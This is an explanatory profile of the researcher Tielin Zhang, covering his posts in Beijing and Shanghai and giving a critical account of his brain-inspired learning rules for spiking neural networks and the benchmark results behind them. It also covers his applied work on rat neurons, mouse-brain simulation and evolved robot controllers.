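# Tielin Zhang: career and research from the Institute of Automation in Beijing to brain science in Shanghai

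## Education and posts in Beijing and Shanghai

Tielin Zhang (张铁林) is a Chinese researcher in artificial intelligence who works on spiking neural networks, a type of network whose units send each other brief pulses, as nerve cells do. He received his doctorate in 2016 from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing (CASIA) and became an associate professor there. He later took a second role as a doctoral supervisor at the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology in Shanghai (CEBSIT). Most of his work concerns training spiking networks with rules borrowed from biology.

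### How a spiking network works

In a conventional artificial neural network (ANN), a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and outputs a continuous number. A unit in a spiking neural network (SNN) also has a value that carries over from one moment to the next, called the membrane potential after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Incoming signals raise the potential and a leak drains it. When it passes a threshold, the unit fires a pulse and the potential resets. Every pulse is the same size, so only the timing and number of pulses can carry information. *Research Advances and New Paradigms for Biology-inspired Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) dates the SNN to 1997, when Wolfgang Maass called networks of spiking neurons the third generation of neural network models.

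The most widely used version of the unit goes by the name "leaky integrate-and-fire". Duzhen Zhang, Tielin Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Synaptic Connections instead of Weights by Genetic Algorithm*, compute it one time step at a time:

v(t) = g × v(t−1) × (1 − s(t−1)) + input(t)

Here v is the potential, g is the fraction of it that remains after the leak, and s is 1 if the unit fired on that step and 0 otherwise, so firing erases the unit's accumulated potential. Suppose g is 0.5 and the threshold is 1. Two upstream units fire at every step through connections with weights 0.4 and 0.2, so the input is 0.6 each time.

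| Step | Left over from the step before | Input | Potential | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.05 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |

The unit fires on every third step. If the input is cut to 0.45, it never fires, because the potential rises towards 0.9 and goes no higher. The order of the inputs also matters. With inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.9, the unit fires on the third step with a potential of 1.15. With the same inputs in reverse, the potential is 0.9, 0.85 and then 0.625, and the unit doesn't fire. A conventional unit that added up the inputs would give the same answer both times. Tielin Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning Convolutional Spiking Neural Network with Biologically-plausible Reward Propagation*, say this sensitivity to order helps SNNs handle signals that unfold in time. SNNs may also save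 energy, since a unit that receives no pulse has almost nothing to compute.

Training is the hard part, because pulses interfere with backpropagation, the standard method for conventional networks. Backpropagation calculates how the final error would change if each weight changed by a tiny amount. It does this by multiplying slopes together, backward from the output, with one slope for each unit on the way. In the example, raising the first weight from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the unit still firing on steps 3, 6 and 9, and any steady input from about 0.572 to 0.666 produces exactly the same pulses. The slope is zero across that whole range, and the output jumps at either edge, so there is no slope to use. A zero anywhere in the product means that the weights behind that unit get no signal about how to change. The potential at each step also depends on the step before, so the method has to trace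 errors back through time as well as through layers.

Chen, Sun and Meng (2026), in *Self-Rectifying Integrate-and-Fire Neuron and Collaborative Trim Training Framework*, call gradient-based differentiation infeasible for SNNs. They instead copy the weights from a trained ANN and then have to correct the errors this conversion introduces. "Infeasible" is too strong for the field as a whole, because many researchers train SNNs with a surrogate gradient. The unit still fires all-or-nothing pulses, but the training calculations replace the jump at the threshold with a gentle slope. Jiahong Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, credit both conversion and surrogate gradients with large advances, and their own spiking network beats its conventional counterpart on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

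Tielin Zhang's quarrel with backpropagation is only partly about slopes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also object that brains do not appear to send detailed errors backward layer by layer, and they look for a rule that a brain could plausibly follow. (They still use a smooth stand-in for the pulse when they adjust the weights.)

### From web data to spikes in Beijing

Before he worked on spiking neural networks, Zhang studied Chinese text on the web. His profile at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lists 49 papers, and the two from 2013 are on this subject. With Yi Zeng, Hongwei Hao and others, he matched names in short texts to entries in a knowledge base. He also helped build a larger knowledge base, CASIA-KB, and Bo Xu was a co-author on that work. In 2014 he published a paper with Zeng and Hao on recommending tourist attractions.

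Zhang turned to neuroscience the same year. At a computational neuroscience meeting in Québec City in July 2014, Zhang, Zeng and Xu presented two abstracts on predicting neural pathways and spikes from recordings of many nerve cells at once. Zhang also co-authored an abstract on Linked Neuron Data, a project at CASIA's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence. According to the centre's page, the project extracted more than five million structured statements about the brain from scientific papers and databases. This is similar to the earlier web work, so the change of field seems less abrupt than it looks from the titles. The project belonged to the centre's Cognitive Brain Modeling Group, which dates from June 2013 and worked mainly on simulating the brain at several scales, from ions up to behaviour.

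In October 2016 Zhang presented a spiking memory network modelled on the hippocampus at a conference in Budapest. He received his doctorate from CASIA the same year, according to a biography at the end of the paper by Duzhen Zhang and colleagues, which lists him as an associate professor at the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence. An undated speaker's biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, has the same details about his doctorate and post. The university profile does not list a first degree or doctoral supervisor.

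Zeng and Xu were his main senior co-authors in these years. *FireFly-S* (2024), a paper on hardware for spiking networks, identifies Zeng as a professor who supervises doctoral students in CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab. Xu came to brain-inspired computing from speech recognition, and he directs CASIA. A count of the papers on Zhang's profile shows how the balance between the two men changed:

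| Years | Papers listed | With Yi Zeng | With Bo Xu | Zhang marked as corresponding author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 13 | 13 | 11 | no marks in the list |
| 2018–2020 | 9 | 7 | 1 | no marks in the list |
| 2021 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2022–2023 | 17 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Xu appears on Zhang's publication list almost from the beginning, so this was not simply a switch from Zeng to Xu. Xu hardly appears between 2018 and 2020, when Zhang published mostly with Zeng's circle, and then returns as Zeng drops out. The change came in 2021, when Zeng and Xu both coauthored Zhang's first paper in *Science Advances*, on a learning rule for spiking and conventional networks. No paper listed after that year includes Zeng, and the documents give no reason for the change.

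Zhang's place in the author list changed at the same time. Of the 17 papers from 2022 and 2023, he is first author of only three and joint first author of two more, but he is corresponding author of nearly all of them, which is usual for someone who has begun to run a group. Among his junior co-authors, Shuncheng Jia, a doctoral candidate interested in auditory signals, is on nine papers in the whole list, and Xiang Cheng, also of CASIA and the university, is on seven. Duzhen Zhang, who came to CASIA as a doctoral candidate after completing a first degree in software engineering at Shandong University in 2019, is on five, mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Liyuan Han is on four, three of them with Qinglai Wei on control problems. Qingyu Wang, another graduate student at CASIA, is on three, including one on speech recognition.

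### The Shanghai centre

Some of Zhang's co-authors on the later papers are neuroscientists at CEBSIT, and the centre's history explains much about his position there. According to Poo, Xu and Tan (2016), in *Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence Technology*, the academy founded a centre for brain science alone in August 2014, hosted by the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai. In 2015 the academy widened it to include intelligence technology. CASIA joined then, along with institutes for computing and semiconductors, according to Wang Liwei, Xu Li and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Science and Brain-like Intelligence Research in Chinese Academy of Sciences*. In the same reorganisation, the centre added research on brain-inspired models and brain-inspired devices, and the academy's brain-mapping programme grew from five projects to nine. Wang and colleagues, most of whom were academy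 officials, wrote that the academy made the change because the two fields had each done well but had borrowed little from each other.

The centre was a network of institutes. Poo and colleagues list the Institute of Neuroscience and CASIA as its joint hosts, with 23 partner institutions. A scientist who joined kept a post at their home institute, under an agreement between the scientist, the institute and the centre. The formal terms required members to give most of their working effort to the centre's team projects and spend at least two weeks a year at another member institution. The centre was also introducing a scheme to give each graduate student two supervisors.

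The organisation chart in the same article reads like a partial index to Zhang's co-authors:

- Mu-ming Poo, who studies how connections between nerve cells change, directed both the centre and the Institute of Neuroscience, and headed the department for the neural basis of cognition. He is on three of Zhang's listed papers.
- Chengyu Li led a team in Poo's department on the brain circuits behind adaptive behaviour. He is on two, including the second *Science Advances* paper, on catastrophic forgetting.
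- Jiulin Du headed the department for new research techniques. He is on one, an article in Chinese about biological structure as a source of network designs.
- Yi Zeng led a team on multi-scale models of neural networks.
- Bo Xu headed the department for brain-inspired devices and systems, and was a deputy director of the centre as well as director of CASIA.

Xu appears to have kept both jobs for a decade, since the biography in Jiahong Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 paper still lists them. Xu, Tielin Zhang's most frequent co-author, therefore held a senior post at each institution well before Zhang had a role at the one in Shanghai. Zhang was also publishing with Poo by October 2021, so his collaboration with Shanghai predates any document that lists him in a position there.

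### A move or a second affiliation

Tielin Zhang's listed affiliations suggest that he did not yet hold the Shanghai post in January 2023. In the paper on reward propagation, which a journal accepted in May 2021, he lists only CASIA, while Xu also lists CEBSIT. In the genetic-algorithm paper, which Duzhen Zhang and colleagues first posted in January 2023, Tielin Zhang lists only CASIA and the university, while Xu again adds CEBSIT. The biography at the end of that paper is weak evidence by itself, because authors reuse biographies, and the one on Underline is almost word for word the same. The affiliations are stronger evidence, because Tielin Zhang could have listed a Shanghai post as Xu did.

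Shanghai appears in the university profile, which describes Zhang as a master's supervisor at CASIA and a doctoral supervisor at CEBSIT. The page has no date, but it lists a paper from the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held in December, and nothing from 2024. The publication list was therefore last updated in late 2023 or soon afterwards. Given the earliest and latest likely dates, Zhang probably took up the Shanghai role during 2023, though early 2024 is possible.

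Zhang's position as of that profile is better described as a dual affiliation than as a move. He gives a street address in the Haidian district of Beijing and another in the Xuhui district of Shanghai, along with an e-mail address at each institute. He advertises for research assistants, postdoctoral researchers, engineers and interns to work in either city. Nothing in the profile suggests that he had given up the Beijing post, and keeping it would fit the way CEBSIT was designed.

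Even so, his Shanghai post seems to have been more than a title. His e-mail address there uses the Institute of Neuroscience's domain, as Poo's does, and his profile lists him as a supervisor of doctoral students, who are usually the core of a Chinese research group, in Shanghai and not in Beijing. He also led a component of Shanghai's special project on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate the brain. His work may plausibly have shifted gradually towards Shanghai, but the profile lists no papers after 2023, so it can't show whether he moved there fully. For the same reason, neither post can safely be described as his present job in December 2026 without mentioning the 2023 date. His rank in Shanghai is also uncertain, because researchers at more than one rank can be doctoral supervisors and his only recorded job title is associate professor at CASIA.

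### Grants and society posts

Zhang's profile lists his funding by role, without amounts or dates. He led components of four larger efforts: a flagship project and a key project in the science ministry's "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" programme for new-generation AI, a class A strategic priority programme of the academy, and the Shanghai brain-computer interface project. He was the overall leader of one project funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one funded by the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, an award from the academy's Youth Innovation Promotion Association, and an "innovation special zone" project whose funder is not named. He also took part in a Beijing city programme on brain-inspired research and a class B strategic priority programme of the academy. The brain-mapping programme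 that grew alongside CEBSIT is also class B, but it is unclear from the profile whether the two are the same.

Both of his listed society posts are in the Chinese Institute of Command and Control. From December 2016 to February 2020 he was a deputy secretary-general of its committee on cognition and behaviour. In December 2022 he joined its committee on cloud control and decision-making for a term that ran until 1 December 2026.

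## Learning rules for spiking networks and how they were tested

When a network with several layers makes a mistake, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of connections to change. Backpropagation calculates this from errors sent backward through the layers. Changes to a connection in the brain depend on more limited information, namely the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals that other cells release nearby. In his main papers, Zhang tries to train networks using signals like these.

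### Plasticity and the papers of 2018

Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening or weakening of a connection between nerve cells through their activity. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the change depends on which of the two cells fires first. *Towards the neuromorphic Cyber-Twin*, a 2025 design for a cyber-defence system, gives the usual formula:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

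Here Δw is the change in the weight, and Δt is the time of the receiving cell's pulse minus the time of the sending cell's pulse. The A constants set the size of the change, and the τ constants set how fast the effect fades as the pulses get further apart. If both A constants are 0.01 and both τ constants are 20 milliseconds, the weight rises by about 0.006 when the receiver fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, and by about 0.001 when it fires 40 milliseconds after. The weight falls by about 0.006 when the receiver fires 10 milliseconds before the sender. So STDP strengthens the connections that could have helped cause a pulse.

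STDP needs only information available at the connection, which doesn't include whether the network got the answer right. In 2015 Diehl and Cook used it without labels in a two-layer network and reached 95% on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. In 2017 Zeng, Zhang and Xu combined seven brain-inspired rules in a deeper network. STDP adjusted the early layers without labels, and a supervised version of Hebb's law, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, trained the last set of connections.

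Zhang's two 2018 conference papers, at AAAI in February and IJCAI in July, continued this approach. He and his co-authors paired STDP with a second process that balances the activity of the whole network. A comparison table by Zhang, Jia and colleagues appears to include the results of both papers. It lists 98.52% on MNIST for "equilibrium learning" with STDP, probably the AAAI method, and 98.64% for "balanced tuning" with STDP, which matches the title of the IJCAI paper. Both networks had three layers.

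### Reward propagation

For his 2021 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, Zhang drew on a different feature of the brain. Some nerve cells release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how other cells behave or learn. According to *SpikePropamine*, one of these, dopamine, closely resembles the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Zhang, Jia and colleagues were most interested in how dopamine goes directly to distant circuits without passing backward through each stage of processing. They likewise send their training signal from the output directly to every hidden layer.

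The signal itself is the correct label, which is less like dopamine because it contains much more information than a reward. From a reward, the network might learn only that "seven" was wrong, but from the label it would learn that the answer was "two".

Training on one image goes as follows:

1. The image enters as a train of pulses, and the units fire over a window of 10 to 100 time steps.
2. The algorithm writes the correct label as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class.
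3. Each hidden layer multiplies this list by its own matrix of random numbers, B, which stays fixed throughout training. The result is a target for each unit in the layer.
4. The weights change according to the gap between the target and the unit's membrane potential, h.

The update rule is:

ΔW = −η × (B × label − h)

where η is the learning rate. Because the label contains a single 1, the multiplication just picks out one column of B. Each hidden unit therefore has a fixed random target for each class, perhaps 0.3 for a "two" and −0.1 for a "seven". As the units move towards their targets, images of different digits produce different patterns of activity, which the output layer can then learn to tell apart.

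On its own, the formula would change all of a unit's incoming weights by the same amount, whatever the upstream units had done. In the experiments, Zhang, Jia and colleagues also used a squared-error measure, the smooth stand-in for the pulse, and Adam, a standard gradient optimiser. The tested method avoids sending errors from layer to layer but still uses gradients within a layer. The researchers suggest that STDP could replace this gradient step.

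They tested it on four datasets with small networks, each with one convolutional layer (which slides small filters across the input), one layer of 1,000 units and an output layer. TIDigits has 4,144 recordings of spoken digits, and DvsGesture has 1,464 recordings of 11 gestures from a camera that outputs pulses directly. The most useful baseline is the same network trained by backpropagation with a surrogate gradient:

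| Dataset | Reward propagation | Backpropagation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.01% | 99.29% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.11% | 57.88% | 4.77 |
| TIDigits, one-dimensional filters | 71.14% | 80.31% | 9.17 |
| TIDigits, two-dimensional filters | 94.86% | 95.10% | 0.24 |
| DvsGesture | 76.04% | 78.21% | 2.17 |

Reward propagation scored lower in every comparison, usually by a small margin. In their summary, Zhang, Jia and colleagues give the largest gap as 4.77 points, but that figure excludes the test on spoken digits with one-dimensional filters. When they stopped converting the input into random pulses, reward propagation reached 57.08% on CIFAR-10 and 80.90% on DvsGesture.

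In a second experiment, which is more informative about the idea itself, the team sent the hidden layers either the label, the error (the output minus the label) or only the sign of the error. On MNIST, all three gave accuracies between 98.85% and 98.99%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 51.21% with the label, 49.48% with the error and 37.85% with the sign. The label also did better than the error on gestures (60.42% against 54.86%) but worse on spoken digits (48.55% against 51.45%). So a hidden layer in these networks can learn about as well from the label as from the error. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that this happens because the label dominates the error, so both push the weights in similar directions. That seems plausible early in training, but less so once the output is close to the label and the error is almost zero.

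The comparisons with other biologically plausible rules are weaker evidence. For MNIST, the table lists two such rules, which appear to be Zhang's own 2018 methods. For CIFAR-10, it lists one, a curiosity-based rule that scored 52.85% and seems to come from a 2020 paper he co-wrote. The table doesn't show how reward propagation compares with plausible rules from other laboratories on either dataset.

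Zhang, Jia and colleagues also report that the network needs at least 50% less computation than a conventional one. They measure this by the share of silent units, which need almost no computation. When 40% of the inputs carried pulses, 53.26% of the convolutional units and 48.52% of the 1,000 units in the next layer were silent on MNIST. The figures for spoken digits were 75.50% and 49.32%. "About half" would be more accurate than "at least 50%", and the measure counts silent units rather than energy used. More importantly, a spiking network trained by backpropagation also has silent units, so this saving comes from the pulses and is little evidence of the learning rule's merits.

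Their theoretical argument about the computation needed for training has a similar weakness. They calculate that this computation grows in proportion to the number of layers for reward propagation, but with the square of that number for backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation also grows in proportion to the number of layers, because it reuses each layer's result when it moves to the layer below. Reward propagation does have a practical advantage, because all the layers can receive their targets at once.

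### Self-backpropagation

Zhang's first *Science Advances* paper, published in October 2021, starts from an experiment on living cells. For *Propagation of activity-dependent synaptic depression in simple neural networks* (1997), Fitzsimonds, Song and Poo grew nerve cells from the hippocampus of rat embryos and looked for isolated groups of three. In the simplest case, cell 1 connects to cell 2, which connects to cell 3. They made cell 2 fire 900 times in six minutes while holding cell 3 at a raised voltage, which weakened the connection from 2 to 3. The connection from 1 to 2 also weakened, although cell 1 had not received the repeated stimulation.

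In 12 groups with only excitatory connections, which push the next cell towards firing, the output connection weakened by an average of 43.5% and the input connection by 27.6%. When the researchers stimulated cell 2 without raising cell 3's voltage, neither change occurred. The weakening never spread forward to the next cell's outputs, and it did not spread backward when the output connection was inhibitory. Fitzsimonds and colleagues concluded that a signal must travel inside the cell from its outputs to its inputs.

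In a press release on Newswise (1997), Poo said the team had shown that "at least part" of the backpropagation algorithm is a plausible brain mechanism. The qualification matters because backpropagation depends on how each connection affects an overall error, and the cells in the dish had no task and no error. The experiments also covered only the weakening of connections, over one step, in tiny cultured networks.

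Poo was a co-author of the 2021 paper, which turns the effect into a training rule called self-backpropagation. The basic network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer. During training, a teaching signal makes the output units fire in the right pattern, and STDP changes the connections between the hidden and output layers. A fraction of that change then passes back to the connections between the input and hidden layers, with different fractions for strengthening and weakening. Information about the right answer therefore reaches the hidden layer through weight changes, without a separate calculation of each hidden unit's error.

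*Multi-plasticity synergy with adaptive mechanism assignment for training spiking neural networks*, published in September 2026, gives equations for a modified version, which takes its starting changes from a Hebbian rule instead of STDP. The algorithm adds up the changes at each hidden unit's output connections and divides by the total for the layer, which gives the unit's share. It then multiplies the local change at the unit's input connections by:

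λf × (1 + λp × share)

The two λ constants lie between 0.1 and 1. If both are 0.5 and three hidden units have output changes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the units' shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their multipliers are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The feedback in this version has a fairly mild effect, making an existing local change larger or smaller. The result fades over time unless new changes renew it.

Zhang and his co-authors claim in the title of their 2021 paper that self-backpropagation improves the efficiency of both spiking and conventional networks. That is a more modest aim than replacing backpropagation. The rule has a similarly modest role in the 2026 work, as one of several plasticity channels that operate together. In the 2025 preprint of *Multi-Plasticity Synergy*, the researchers describe self-backpropagation as one of many methods that rely on only one or two learning mechanisms.

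The most detailed application by a mostly separate team is *Emotional brain network decoded by biological spiking neural network* (Hubo Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a study of brain signals. The team recruited 49 people at Peking University and excluded one for moving too much. Participants watched eight film clips, two each for fear, sadness, happiness and a neutral mood, while 62 electrodes recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The network had 100 input units, 200 hidden units and either one or four outputs, and it learned through self-backpropagation, STDP and short-term plasticity. Its accuracy was 86.36% for fear, 95.18% for sadness and 89.09% for happiness.

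These results show that the rule can work on noisy recordings as well as on clean benchmarks, but the accuracies are probably too high. Xu and colleagues repeatedly removed the least useful electrode and used accuracy to choose among the resulting models. They also showed every participant the clips in the same order, with neutral ones first and frightening ones last, so slow changes in the recordings during a session could have helped the network tell the emotions apart. The study is also not fully independent of Zhang, because its listed affiliations include a laboratory at CASIA, his institute.

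Zhang's University of Chinese Academy of Sciences profile also lists a 2023 paper with Qingyu Wang and Bo Xu on a rule called self-lateral propagation. The name is reminiscent of another result from the 1997 experiments, in which weakening also spread sideways, from one output connection of a cell to another. In 10 groups, when one output weakened by an average of 43.8%, another output of the same cell weakened by 41.9%.

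### Neuromodulation against forgetting

The second *Science Advances* paper, from August 2023, deals with networks that learn one task after another. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* explains that a network that learns task A and then task B can quickly lose A, because training on B overwrites the weights used for A. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is especially severe when new classes arrive in stages. For example, a network might learn the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and then have to recognise all ten, even though the later stages included no examples of the earlier digits.

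*A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called neuromodulation-assisted credit assignment, or NACA. An expectation signal sets the level of a simulated neuromodulator at selected connections. That level has a nonlinear effect on how much each connection can strengthen or weaken, so the same activity can cause a large change at one connection and hardly any at another. According to Casadomo (2023), a Spanish trade publication, the neuromodulator pathway is a matrix that turns an incoming stimulus into dopamine-like supervision signals.

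The two 2021 rules determine what training signal reaches a hidden layer. NACA also controls which connections may change, which should protect old skills. If learning to recognise a 2 leaves most of the connections for a 0 unchanged, the network can keep both skills. Cichon and Gan found a biological parallel in living animals in 2015, when they showed that different movement tasks strengthened connections on separate branches of nerve cells. *Leveraging dendritic properties* also describes this work.

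Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested NACA on ordinary classification and on five class-by-class learning tasks of varying difficulty, in both spiking and conventional networks. They report high accuracy, much less forgetting and substantially less computation. They also mapped the weight changes and found them sparse and targeted, which they suggest explains the reductions in forgetting and computation. The map fits that explanation, but it can't by itself show how much of the benefit comes from changing few connections and how much from choosing the right ones. An equally sparse rule that picked connections at random would be a useful control.

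One comparison method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. Another approach is rehearsal, in which a network generates its own examples of earlier material. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) report that this can prevent forgetting in simple class-by-class tasks but becomes difficult on a larger scale. Networks could therefore already avoid forgetting on small sequences before NACA, and its more distinctive claim is that it needs little computation. Other groups can check that claim because Zhang's institute released the code for *A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting* in June 2023, two months before the paper appeared.

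### Small benchmarks and the comparison with gradients

Small benchmarks can show whether a new rule trains a hidden layer at all and how it compares with other rules in the same network, but they are poor evidence of whether the rule will scale. MNIST is so easy that it barely separates the better methods. The three reward-propagation signals differed by 0.14 points on MNIST and by more than 13 on CIFAR-10.

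Depth is the larger problem. Self-backpropagation has to send a change back only once to reach every connection in a three-layer network, but it would have to do so dozens of times in a network of 50 layers, and the signal might fade or lose its connection to the task. Reward propagation reaches every layer directly, but its targets are random and so aren't matched to what the next layer needs. One output layer may be able to use a random pattern, but it is much less clear that a long series of layers could build on one another this way.

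*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, reports that learning from a single global error broadcast through neuromodulators is slow and does not scale with network size. This finding does not apply directly to Zhang's rules, because a label carries more information than a single error value and NACA targets selected connections. The finding still makes tests on large networks more important.

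Researchers have run such tests for gradient training. *Towards Memory and Time Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of time steps, and reports competitive results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, later gradient-based spiking networks have passed 94%, against 57.08% for reward propagation. Much of that difference is probably due to the later networks being deeper. An earlier gradient-trained network with two spiking convolutional layers scored 50.70%, and when Zhang, Jia and colleagues used the same network for both methods, backpropagation beat reward propagation by less than five points. Reward propagation therefore seems slightly worse than gradient training in shallow networks. Finding out how it compares in deep ones would require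 training the same deep network both ways on a dataset like ImageNet.

Gradient training has also become less dependent on conventional computers. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware*, published in 2024, describes exact backpropagation running entirely on a spiking chip, using MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. This weakens the practical case for alternatives to backpropagation, but not the argument that brains probably learn in some other way.

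Other researchers have continued to work on that question. *Contrastive signal–dependent plasticity* (Ororbia, 2024) reports that its rule, which needs no special feedback connections, consistently outperformed other plausible rules in spiking networks with internal loops. In *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (2026), Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues let an error signal spread from unit to unit, much as a chemical diffuses through tissue. Units with no direct feedback could then learn from the signal's local concentration, which improved learning on three benchmark tasks.

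## Applied work on brain data, control and chips

Zhang's best-documented applied projects don't use his own learning rules, so they give little idea of how well those rules would work on practical tasks. He classified rat brain cells with conventional networks, helped develop a robot controller that improves through simulated evolution, and co-wrote a 2024 paper on an image classifier that learns through surrogate gradients.

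### Rat neurons and a simulated mouse brain

Neuroscientists have not settled how many types of nerve cell a rat has. One way to sort the cells is by shape, and *Neuron type classification in rat brain* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) combines two neural networks to do this. An 18-layer convolutional network takes three flat images of the cell, one along each axis, and summarises the cell in 512 numbers. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, takes a list of points along the cell's branches and produces another 128 numbers. It has five blocks connected in the shape of a tree, like the cell itself. A small third network uses all 640 numbers to pick a type.

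The team took about 35,000 labelled rat cells from NeuroMorpho, a public database, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. The cells belonged to 12 types, two of them glia, which support neurons. The team also reconstructed 2.6 million unlabelled cells from images of a single rat brain from Qingming Luo's laboratory. To prepare the image network for the main task, they trained it to compress and then rebuild pictures of these unlabelled cells.

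| Method | Accuracy, 2 classes | Accuracy, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier with 19 hand-designed measurements | 84.78% | 81.64% |
| Image network | 84.04–87.87% | 83.24–86% |
| Tree network | 90.24% | 90.33% |
| Both networks combined | 90.57% | 91.90% |

Most of the improvement over hand-designed measurements came from the tree network. Adding the images raised accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points with two classes and 1.57 with 12. The 91.90% score is the best of six combined versions, which differed in their learning rates and in where the two networks joined. The other five scored between 88.52% and 91.13%, and two of them did worse than the tree network alone. Combining the networks probably helps a little with the right settings.

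Zhang describes this project on his University of Chinese Academy of Sciences profile as the reconstruction and classification of 2.5 million neurons. The accuracy figures apply only to the labelled cells from the public database. Nobody had labelled the 2.6 million reconstructed cells, so their classification could not be scored. Many of these cells also lacked their longest branches, because the fast reconstruction method missed distant connections.

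Zhang also describes himself as one of the main contributors to a spiking simulation of a whole mouse brain, with 71 million neurons (about as many as a real mouse has) in 213 regions. He doesn't say who led the project or what the simulation reproduced. The leader was most likely Yi Zeng, who ran the Shanghai centre's team on multi-scale models. CASIA's page on its own brain simulator lists Zhang as a former team member but doesn't name a leader either.

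Two of his earlier papers suggest what he may have contributed. He co-authored Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Parallel Brain Simulator* (2016), which describes a platform for simulating brain networks at several scales. In 2017 he was first author of a paper on working out the mouse brain's fine wiring from coarser maps, a problem any simulation of single cells must handle.

*BrainCog* (2022), a paper on a spiking-network platform with ties to CASIA, describes a much smaller mouse model, also with 213 regions, that has 80,620 neurons of six types. Connections between its regions follow the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas. The only result is that the neurons fire without outside stimulation. If the 71-million-neuron simulation was a larger version of this model, it may have produced the same result, but the link is a guess. Spontaneous firing is weak evidence of realism because networks with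 very different wiring can produce it. A stronger test would compare the simulated activity with recordings from living mice. Size was probably not the main obstacle, because the platform's developers also ran a macaque model with 1.21 billion neurons on CASIA's computers.

*BrainCog* includes an experiment that appears to come from a 2021 paper by Qian Zhang, Zeng, Tielin Zhang and Taoyi Yang. The researchers built a six-layer model of a column of prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory, and tested how well it could hold an image. When they replaced the model's rodent neurons with human ones and left the wiring and other settings unchanged, its output became more accurate and complete. The suggested reason is that human neurons have a lower membrane capacitance, so they fire more easily.

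### Robot control and speech

Zhang's work on control uses reinforcement learning. Many such systems have an "actor" network, which chooses actions, and a "critic" network, which estimates how well the actor is doing and guides it during training. Tielin Zhang and Duzhen Zhang were joint first authors of a paper on a spiking actor at the AAAI conference in 2022, and a 2023 paper extended the idea to several cooperating agents. Spiking actors often learn alongside a conventional critic. The finished controller can then run on pulses, but training still needs backpropagation and the energy it uses.

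Duzhen Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid that cost with their genetic algorithm. Their controller has a layer of 64 spiking units between its sensors and its outputs. The weights are random and never change, so the algorithm can only decide which connections exist. It works like this:

1. Every possible connection gets a score. The connection exists if the score is zero or more.
2. The algorithm creates 200 networks in pairs. It draws small random scores for one network and reverses their signs for its partner, so each starts with exactly the connections the other lacks.
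3. Each network controls a simulated robot for one episode of 1,000 steps, and the total reward is its fitness.
4. The best 50 networks become parents. The top ten also run ten more episodes each, to find the best network of that generation more reliably.
5. The algorithm copies randomly chosen parents and makes small random changes to their scores to produce the next 200 networks.

For example, a change of −0.010 would take a connection's score from 0.004 to −0.006, and the connection would disappear. A connection with a score of 0.05 would survive the same change, so connections that have built up high scores are hard to lose.

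To choose an action, the network receives the same sensor readings four times in a row. Its output units accumulate potential without firing, and the highest potential each unit reaches sets the torque at a joint.

The team compared the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard gradient-based algorithm, which trained a conventional network of the same size on a million steps of experience. The evolved networks reached PPO's average reward on all three harder tasks and got the maximum score on a simple one, balancing a pole on a cart.

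| Task | Generations to match PPO | Steps of experience | Calculated saving in training energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (a two-dimensional cheetah) | 61 | 18.3 million | 6.5 times |
| Swimming | 18 | 5.4 million | 21.9 times |
| Standing up (a humanoid) | 4 | 1.2 million | 87.9 times |

Spikes account for only a small part of these savings. PPO passes each step of experience through its two networks about 100 times, counting forward and backward passes, whereas the genetic algorithm uses it once. On the running task, a conventional network evolved over the same number of generations would still use only about a fifth of the energy PPO uses. After training, the conventional controller uses only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much energy as the spiking one. The spiking controller's first layer takes ordinary numbers from the sensors, and on the running task that layer accounts for about 96% of its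 energy. Even if the spiking units never fired, the conventional controller would use only about 1.35 times as much energy.

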